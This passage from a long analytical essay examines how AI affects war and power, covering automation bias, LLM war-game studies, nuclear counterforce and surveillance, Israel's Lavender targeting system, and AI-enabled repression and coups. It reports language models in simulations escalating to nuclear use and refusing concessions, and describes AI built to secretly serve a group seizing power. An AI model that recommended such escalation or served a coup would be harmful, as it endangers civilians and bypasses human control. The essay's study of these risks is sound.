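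Whether they would catch that many depends on how willing they are to doubt the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and stop looking for errors. It predicts that the bias will be worst while a technology is new and people overrate it. Time pressure makes the problem worse by pushing people towards quick, intuitive judgements. A rule that requires human approval should therefore also specify how long the person has to decide.

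### Why each side might delegate more

Robert Work, then the American deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that this restraint might not last against "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines". Two rival countries could both prefer to have people make these decisions and still delegate them to machines, because neither wants to be the only one slowed by waiting for human approval.

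States also have reasons to hold back. Leaders generally want to control whether a conflict grows, and a weapon that decides for itself takes away some of that control. Altmann and Sauer accept that armies worry that autonomous weapons could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could stop them. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat faster as well as victory. Cautious generals could take that as a reason to keep people in charge, but fear could lead others to get the fastest machines available.

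Another motive for changing how much autonomy weapons have is to signal resolve. Players did this in a wargame by the American research institute RAND, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). This makes some sense, because a threat is harder to dismiss when nobody can call it off. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats may have been more credible for the same reason. But a player who gives up control to look determined also removes the check that would catch a false alarm.

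In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be bad at understanding human signals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends wargaming more scenarios. The game illustrates how people could lose control, but we can't judge from one game how likely that is. The outcome of any game about future weapons also depends heavily on how people decide the machines will behave.

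Speed could also tempt a government to attack on purpose. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms are cheap and hard to stop when they arrive from many directions at once, so the side that strikes first may gain a large advantage. Fearon's bargaining model predicts that peace deals will break down under this condition. Altmann and Sauer worry most about attacks on nuclear forces. Even a small chance that an attacker could destroy all of a rival's missiles would make the rival nervous.

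Fast conventional war could make the leaders of nuclear-armed states even more nervous. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision may plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, or give local commanders advance authority to fire. The article considers this less likely in states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the danger would be greatest in countries with small or vulnerable arsenals. But it also says there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

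### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries, as Rivera and colleagues did in 2024. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that study escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

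Payne ran a more elaborate version with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which would destroy the enemy's homeland.

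| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of war games without a deadline and in every game with one. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side back down only 25% of the time.

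The simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less aggressive choice. These accidents resemble the false alarm in the river valley, because the opponent sees an attack and cannot tell that it was a mistake. But Payne set the accident rate, so the game is no evidence of how often real weapons go wrong.

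Later experiments suggest that the rules of a game strongly affect how aggressive the models are. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the dispute escalated to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and also let players write any move instead of picking from a list.

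Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in what the instructions called an academic game. Each model's country could launch a nuclear strike to destroy a rival that had no nuclear weapons, winning at once and facing no retaliation. Five of the models launched in nearly every version of the game. When its country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. If one such instruction can more than double the launch rate, no single figure from this kind of game describes how the model would behave in general.

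Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing eight models on 151 situations written by experts, with variations, and asking every question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation situations, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of its answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, though it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time.

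These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because they are per move and Payne's are per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, about 45% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the goals, the deadlines and how each side reacted to the other.

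These experiments with language models are not good evidence about weapons in the field. The computer on the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had software for recognising targets, not for judging how a strike would affect its country's reputation. The main dangers with such a weapon are that it matches the wrong target or responds too fast, and having a language model choose among paragraphs about strategy tests neither. The experiments are more relevant to decision-support systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, but Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may still shape the assessments those people read. A model that gives a different answer when the question is repeated is a risk in itself, and staff who ask only once may never notice.

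### Whether rivals are in an arms race

Machine speed could cause an accidental war even without a race to build autonomous weapons, so the claim that there is a race needs separate evidence. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition from an American government office, under which an arms race is unstable when one side's deployment provokes a response from the other that leads the first to deploy still more.

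Many countries are building such weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues listed at least 24 models of loitering munition from 16 countries. As of 2024, the Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months, while China and Russia planned to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. Altmann and Sauer expect rivals to copy each other quickly, because the parts are cheap and the software is easy to copy or steal. In 2015 a group of AI researchers warned in an open letter that an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead.

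*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the label "arms race" outright, while accepting that military competition in AI is dangerous. Countries can build similar weapons at the same time for reasons of their own, such as cost. The maker of the Valkyrie, an American drone that flies alongside crewed jets, has put its price at $2 million to $5 million, less than a crewed aircraft. An air force might want it for that reason even if its rivals had nothing similar.

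The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of each side reacting to the other, as jamming pushed both armies towards drones that need no radio link. The evidence is more mixed among the largest powers. The United States adopted its "third offset" strategy, with AI and robotics at its centre, to counter rising powers, so its plans are partly a reaction to others. To meet the 1985 definition of a race, there would also need to be evidence that China or Russia expanded a programme because of an American one, and that the United States expanded its own again in reply.

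*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that even if there is no arms race, competitors who think they are in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

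## Whether surveillance of rival forces steadies or unsettles peace

A government that can count its rival's weapons is less likely to imagine an arms race that isn't happening. It can also see an invasion force gathering and check whether the rival is keeping to a treaty. For these reasons, some political scientists think military reconnaissance makes war less likely. Others worry that better sensors will reveal where a country hides its nuclear missiles. An enemy that knew where they all were might try to destroy them in a single attack, and a country that feared such an attack might fire first.

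### Satellites and surprise attacks

Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested the first argument in a 2021 study of spy satellites. According to their summary for the Lowy Institute, they recorded which countries had such satellites between 1950 and 2010 and compared this with data on military disputes between states. Countries with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack, even after Early and Gartzke allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. In their summaries, they describe the difference as statistically significant but don't give its size, so readers can't tell whether a satellite protects a country as well as, say, an alliance does.

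The comparison also does not rule out other causes. Most of the first countries with spy satellites also had nuclear weapons, which discourage attacks for a different reason. The factors listed in the summaries do not include nuclear weapons, though the lists may be incomplete.

Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites take away surprise. An invader does better against an unprepared defender, but it has to gather tanks and troops first, and it knows satellites can photograph them. Most other kinds of spying stop working once the target finds out. A government can expel a spy or repair a hacked network, but it can't easily hide an armoured division from a satellite, even if it knows the satellite is overhead. Satellites also help attackers. Early and Gartzke reply that both sides know about this advantage, so the weaker side will usually make concessions instead of fighting. In Fearon's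 bargaining model, satellites give both sides a better shared estimate of who would win. They reveal much less about the losses each side expects from a war, and state A gambled because of uncertainty about those losses.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard test of the argument. During the build-up, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that President Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force Russia would need without surprise. They also warned that satellites can show what an army is doing but not why. Many observers saw the pictures of Russian troops and concluded that Putin was bluffing. After the invasion, Early and Gartzke argued in 360info that even a good deterrent sometimes fails, and that surveillance had still made Russia's task harder. American and British warnings forced Russian commanders to change their plans, and satellite images helped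 Ukraine find and attack Russian columns. One failure doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it shows that a government may attack in full view if it expects to win.

### Checking arms agreements

Early in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites ended this shortage. They also made it easier to agree on limits, because each country could count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. The two governments' 1972 missile agreements banned interference with the satellites each used to check on the other.

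Checking compliance with a treaty takes much less information than planning an attack. Someone checking a treaty needs to know how many launchers exist and can count them while they are parked, whereas an attacker needs to know where each launcher will be when the weapon arrives. The negotiators of the 1991 START treaty used this difference. Either side could ask the other to leave some of its mobile launchers in the open for several hours so that satellites could count them, and the launchers could then be moved and hidden again.

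### Why hidden missiles deter an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, not on the total number. If a country kept 1,000 missiles in one place, an enemy might destroy them all, so the country's leaders would feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. With 50 missiles on well-hidden trucks, they could wait to find out whether a warning was a false alarm. When both sides have a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by striking first.

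Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is weakening this protection. States have relied on hardened silos, concealment and large numbers of weapons. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. That change came from better accuracy, since silos don't move and their positions were already known. Better sensors mainly threaten submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which depend on concealment.

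In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send what they detect to commanders much faster. AI could help with the volume of data. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher on AI and national security, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can digest. Engineers could train software to recognise launchers from existing pictures, including those of launchers China parades through Beijing. Even an approximate location would help, because an attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

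### How many launchers would survive

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average 50 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*<sup>50</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
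| 99% | 0.5 | About 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

A system that finds and destroys 90% of a rival's launchers would almost certainly leave the attacker facing retaliation. At 99%, the attacker would still run a 40% risk that at least one launcher survived. The improvement matters a great deal, though, because it turns a nearly hopeless attack into one that a reckless or frightened leader might consider.

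A larger force is also harder to destroy completely. If the country had 200 launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A treaty that cut the force to 50 would raise that chance to 60%. Lieber and Press therefore warn that further nuclear reductions could be destabilising. Satellites could help two governments agree on cuts that leave both more exposed, unless the treaty also limits the weapons and sensors that threaten the remaining launchers.

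It is unrealistic to assume that each launcher's fate is independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software against all of them. Suppose the system works perfectly nine times in ten, but one time in ten a new kind of netting hides every launcher from the software and all 50 survive. On average five launchers still survive, as in the first row of the table. But the chance that none survives is now 90% instead of 0.5%, and the chance that all 50 survive is 10%. Shared failures can therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. As Winter-Levy points out, the attacker can't rehearse such a strike on the real targets, so it would have to guess how its failures are related.

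Decoys help the defender more reliably. If the country adds 150 dummy launchers that the software can't distinguish from real ones, and the attacker has enough warheads for only 100 targets, each real launcher has an even chance of escaping attack. About 25 of the 50 will survive, even if each warhead has a 99% chance of destroying its target.

### Finding mobile launchers in practice

Defenders have other cheap ways to hide. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed with Winter-Levy, lists driving at night or under cloud, hiding in tunnels and covering roads with netting. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, but launchers can still move when no satellite is in view. According to the Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal and so not strong evidence, a launcher can move tens of kilometres during gaps of tens of minutes. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an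 hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, though the roads would narrow the search. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites to lengthen the gaps, but this might widen the conflict.

A letter published by the American Physical Society (APS) criticized Lieber and Press for not comparing progress in finding weapons with progress in hiding them. The criticism is fair. Better sensors since 1991 have made hiding weapons harder for a country that does nothing new, but most nuclear-armed countries have strong reasons to adapt.

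Hiding also works only if the launchers have left their bases. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where they are easy targets. A surprise attack would therefore need little tracking, while an attack in a crisis would need a great deal because the launchers would already have dispersed. But dispersing them can look like preparation for war, so a country may hesitate to do it when it would gain the most protection.

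### Finding submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. But Lieber and Press note that during some periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to noisy Soviet vessels and partly to geography, since the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

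ANU's *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020) predicted that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to disappear. More recent assessments disagree. Stefanick (2025) finds that new underwater technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over an extended time, because of the geography and physics of tracking them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only AI that processes sounds from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, could improve detection. Sanchez expects that gain to be gradual and considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

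Some Chinese articles are more optimistic about hunting submarines. Asia Times reports a claim that an AI-assisted system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, but cites two British defence analysts who say that this would require many layers of connected sensors. Even if the claim were true, an enemy with ten submarines at sea would have a 40% chance of keeping at least one, assuming each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

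### Whether an AI lead could change the balance

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that a disarming strike could become feasible, perhaps by the mid-2030s. It argues that a country with a large lead in AI could automate much of the engineering that makes satellites and missiles expensive, and then build far more of them than its rival could counter. Large groups of radar satellites would look for launchers and the wakes of submarines. Satellites with lasers would search the upper 200 metres of the sea in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found.

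Pimpale's plan also relies on missile defence to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If five missiles survived and eight interceptors were available for each, the defence would stop all five about 99% of the time, assuming independent misses. But if each missile also released nine convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would be 5% at best. Pimpale proposes making interceptors cheap enough to build tens of thousands. The defence would lose a spending contest if an interceptor cost $10 million and a missile $1 million, but it could win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

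Designing satellites faster does not put thousands of them into orbit, and rivals could watch the launches and respond. Sanchez's findings are a more direct objection, because cheaper satellites won't help much against submarines if satellites are poor at detecting them. Pimpale's case is therefore more convincing for missiles on land than for those at sea.

A country may react to surveillance of its nuclear forces long before a rival could disarm it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that China and Russia are concerned that American tracking of mobile launchers will eventually threaten their ability to retaliate. The possible responses they list include building more silos, making missiles more mobile and planning to launch on warning of an attack. More mobility makes a first strike less tempting. Launching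 on warning may also deter one, but it leaves less time to recognise a false alarm.

### When watching helps and when it threatens

Reconnaissance is most likely to prevent war when it reveals slow preparations that the other side can answer without attacking. A country that sees tanks gathering can call up reserves or ask its allies for help. But knowing where a nuclear launcher is hidden is militarily useful mainly for destroying it.

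The effect of surveillance also depends on who can see whom. When both sides have a good view, neither can count on surprise. A third country can improve the weaker side's view by sharing its images, as the United States did with Ukraine. If only one side can find the other's missiles, the other has more reason to fear an attack. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) suggests negotiations to keep retaliatory forces viable, and a treaty could in principle limit the satellites or interceptors that threaten them. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would agree, since it would give up more than it gained. It might agree if it were unsure of its own technology. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

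A sighting of a mobile launcher helps an attacker only until the launcher moves. If a satellite photographs the launcher once an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher has time to move, though the photograph is still good enough for counting launchers. The risk is greater when the attacker's weapons are close. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Between neighbours the time can be much shorter. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

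## Surveillance of populations, targeting and the concentration of power

An army can track people much as it tracks missile launchers, and people are easier to find because most carry phones. In Gaza, the Israeli army has combined such tracking with software that helps its officers decide whom to attack. Similar software could help a government find its opponents at home, and machines could then do some of the work that now requires police and soldiers.

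### From phone records to an air strike

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli army disputes much of what they said.

The process starts with bulk data. Abraham reports that Lavender analysed information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes another tool, which reportedly tracked more than a million phones to show how many people had left each of 620 blocks on a map. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from this tool in the code of an Israeli army website, where the army had apparently left it by mistake. The data matched Israeli troop positions in mid-November 2023, though Human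 Rights Watch could not confirm the data's source.

The army then has to connect the data to particular people. Ynetnews, citing the New York Times, reports that Israeli intelligence officials confirmed the use of facial recognition in Gaza. A phone is a less reliable way to identify someone. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer called B., said that militants often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or some other man, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

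According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch believes it does this through "positive unlabeled learning", in which engineers supply data on people they consider militants and on a much larger population whose status nobody has checked. The software finds traits that the first group shares and looks for them in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests traits for such a system, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address, though many civilians also change phones and addresses in a war.

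Officers choose the threshold score above which a person becomes a possible target. Because most residents are not militants, a small change in the threshold can flag many more people who are not militants. Suppose that 30,000 of the 2.3 million residents are militants. At a strict threshold, the software might flag 80% of the militants and 0.1% of everyone else, which is 24,000 militants and about 2,300 other people. At a looser threshold, it might flag 90% of the militants and 1% of everyone else. This would add 3,000 militants and about 20,000 other people to the list, and almost half the people on it would not be militants.

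Abraham's sources said officers checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak would have had no such links. But B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, so the 90% figure may not hold for names added at a different threshold. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians.

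Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home, so that the air force could bomb that place. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but confirmed no other technical details.

The army denies using these tools to carry out unlawful strikes and denies that any software selects targets by itself (IDF 2024, last updated in October 2026). The two accounts differ most on what happens after the scoring.

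| Step | Abraham's sources | The army |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | From about two weeks into the war, officers treated a high score almost as an order | An analyst identifies every target, and a person's presence in the database is not enough |
| Approval | An officer spent about 20 seconds checking that the person was male | An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's choice |
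| Attack | In the first weeks, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | A commander weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike |

The army's denial and the accounts of Abraham's sources could both be accurate if commanders waived the army's procedures or officers ignored them. The army mostly describes what those procedures require, while the sources describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. In the sources' accounts, an officer still approved each target, so they were not describing a machine that ordered strikes without people.

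The army's description of Lavender as a "general-purpose database" is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 presented a tool "for finding new terrorists" that ranked people by their resemblance to known ones. Human Rights Watch thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The officer stressed that people make the final decisions, but the lecture does not show how carefully they made them after October 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

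David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, human rules were at fault, not malfunctioning machines. Abraham's account partly supports this. People set the threshold, shortened the checks and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. B. preferred the software to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because it worked "coldly".

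But the software made those rules practical. In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, because such strikes often killed whole families and the law requires civilian harm to be proportionate. The list held only a few dozen names, so officers could investigate each one. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, and officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people individually. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working eight hours a day could approve 37,000 names in less than a month. The commander of Unit 8200 had described human analysts as a "bottleneck" in wartime. If Abraham's sources are right, mass surveillance removed a limit on how intensely the army could fight this war, though it did not start it.

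### Whether autonomous weapons need mass surveillance

A person approves Lavender's targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons will create a demand for the same kind of data. Developers need data to train and test software that recognises targets, and armies need more once they deploy it. Civilians' photographs, phone records and social media posts therefore become militarily useful, which gives governments a reason to collect them from whole populations in peacetime as well as in war. Ukraine has identified Russian soldiers with Clearview AI, which matches faces against pictures taken from social media. European data protection law and the EU's AI Act both exempt military uses, so few rules prevent this. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also says that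 AI-based autonomous weapons would probably require mass surveillance.

This claim is too broad. The Harpy needs a library of radar signals, and a drone that attacks propane tanks needs pictures of propane tanks, but neither needs a file on anyone. The argument is much stronger for a weapon that hunts a named person, or one that tries to distinguish a militant in ordinary clothes from a shopkeeper. Such a weapon could take its targets directly from a list like Lavender's, without an officer reviewing each one for even 20 seconds.

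Privacy International disputes one possible defence of such weapons, that better data would help them hit the right people. It argues that large datasets also contain more errors and biases, and cites Lavender as a case in which more data mainly produced more targets. Human Rights Watch supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This would remove much of the demand for data that Privacy International fears, but armies would still want the data for decision-support systems.

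### How many people a ruler needs

At home, the main worry is that these technologies could free a ruler from depending on other people. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers have needed many people to watch a population and use force against it.
2. Some of those people may refuse, so a ruler has to avoid orders that too many would disobey.
3. AI surveillance and armed robots reduce the number of people a ruler needs.
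4. Refusal will therefore restrain rulers less.

In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what most people will do. Amodei imagines AI that reads all of a country's messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly, and swarms of armed drones that follow every citizen. Amodei's greatest fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei worries most about China, but also about democracies and AI companies.

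Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe several ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could secretly design software to serve them, which the armed forces later adopt. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else is equipped to stop.

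History partly supports the second premise. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and crushed the protest.

Refusal matters more when a ruler needs many people. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 commanders and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. With three commanders, it is 73%. This calculation is too simple, because a ruler can often replace a commander who refuses, as happened in Beijing. One refusal may also encourage others, which would make a large force even less dependable.

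Some evidence supports the third premise for surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police agencies that had bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police officers and shifted their staff towards skilled desk jobs that go with the technology. There is no comparable evidence for armed robots. The robots would need engineers, spare parts, electricity and working software, and the engineers could refuse too. A ruler who relied on 50 technicians instead of 50,000 soldiers would have far fewer people to keep loyal, but might find each of them much harder to replace.

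Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and such systems might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. This protects people only if the ruler cannot retrain the systems. Citizens might also use AI to defend themselves, but Amodei argues that they would need models about as powerful as the government's and are unlikely to have them.

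### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to measure whether surveillance weakens opposition. A simple comparison could make cameras look useless, or even like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues combined local records of unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts.

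Beraja and colleagues first showed that police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose in the quarter after local unrest. Police in these places also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests they meant to use the software. To measure how the AI affected later protests, the researchers used weather, which influences how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. In prefectures where the police had already built up more AI, the same protest-favoring weather led to less unrest. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect local wealth or technical skill.

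This is good evidence that facial recognition helped the authorities keep order. But the unrest data come from news reports, so a place where officials got better at keeping protests out of the news would also look calmer. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

They also found that repression helped the companies. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software products, including some for ordinary commercial customers. Firms with these contracts also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance technology to control protest may therefore help companies improve that technology.

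*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population content, for instance by paying for clinics and schools. If surveillance identifies the few hundred people who would organise a revolt, it is cheaper to arrest them. Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that did not yet have them. Surveillance led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods.

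Xu's results are closer to direct evidence of repression than a fall in protests would be, since protests could also fall because people expected the police to identify them. But the results don't show that surveillance makes repression bloodier. A government that can arrest 200 organisers at home may never need to order troops to fire on a crowd of 20,000, in which case fewer people would die and the dictatorship would be more secure.

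### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

Other governments can import these tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136 countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies averaged 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI only relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. They bought more from China than strong democracies did, with an average of 2.2 deals compared with 1.6, and less from the United States, with 0.8 compared with 2.4.

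The timing of the imports is more suggestive, because autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, with no sign of a rise beforehand. This pattern did not appear in strong democracies or in imports of other advanced technology from China. The imports also coincided with a wider decline in political institutions, but this does not mean that they caused it. A government determined to hold on to power may buy cameras in the same year that it weakens the courts, even though it would have weakened the courts without the cameras.

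The data on deals come mostly from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. Firms might be especially reluctant to publicise sales to repressive governments. Beraja and colleagues thought this reluctance was most likely with American exports, and they found very similar results when they left those out. A signed contract also does not show that the system works or that the police use it against dissidents.

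### From repression at home to war abroad

Repression threatens peace inside a country even if it never leads to war with another. The evidence that it also makes international war more likely is much weaker. Democracies rarely fight one another, though they fight other kinds of state fairly often. If AI helped turn democracies into dictatorships, this peace between democracies would cover fewer pairs of countries. The same reasoning does not apply when AI only helps an existing dictatorship survive.

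Dictatorships also differ from one another in how often they start military conflicts. Jessica Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, found that those in which powerful civilian officials could hold the leader to account were no more warlike overall than democracies. Military juntas started more conflicts, and so did leaders whom nobody around them could restrain.

This finding is the argument's most plausible link between domestic power and war. If AI let the leader of a ruling party do without party colleagues and generals, the country could move from the more peaceful group to the more warlike one, even if ordinary citizens were no worse off. But nobody has yet observed AI causing such a change. Weeks also suggests that unrestrained leaders are more warlike partly because of the kind of people who reach that position. If so, giving a cautious party leader the same freedom might have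 less effect.

Surveillance could remove some reasons for war. A leader who might otherwise start a foreign crisis to distract the public has less need to do so if surveillance prevents unrest. But dictators who fear a coup often keep their own armies divided and poorly trained, and if surveillance removed that fear, they could build armies capable of conquest. Research on regime types does not establish which effect would be larger.

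Amodei describes another way AI could lead to international conflict, in which a country with a large lead in AI conquers others that cannot defend themselves. This depends on the size of the lead, not on how the country treats its citizens. He also describes a world in which several AI powers cannot defeat one another but each represses its own population. That could be terrible for billions of people even if the powers never fought each other.

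### Surveillance as protection

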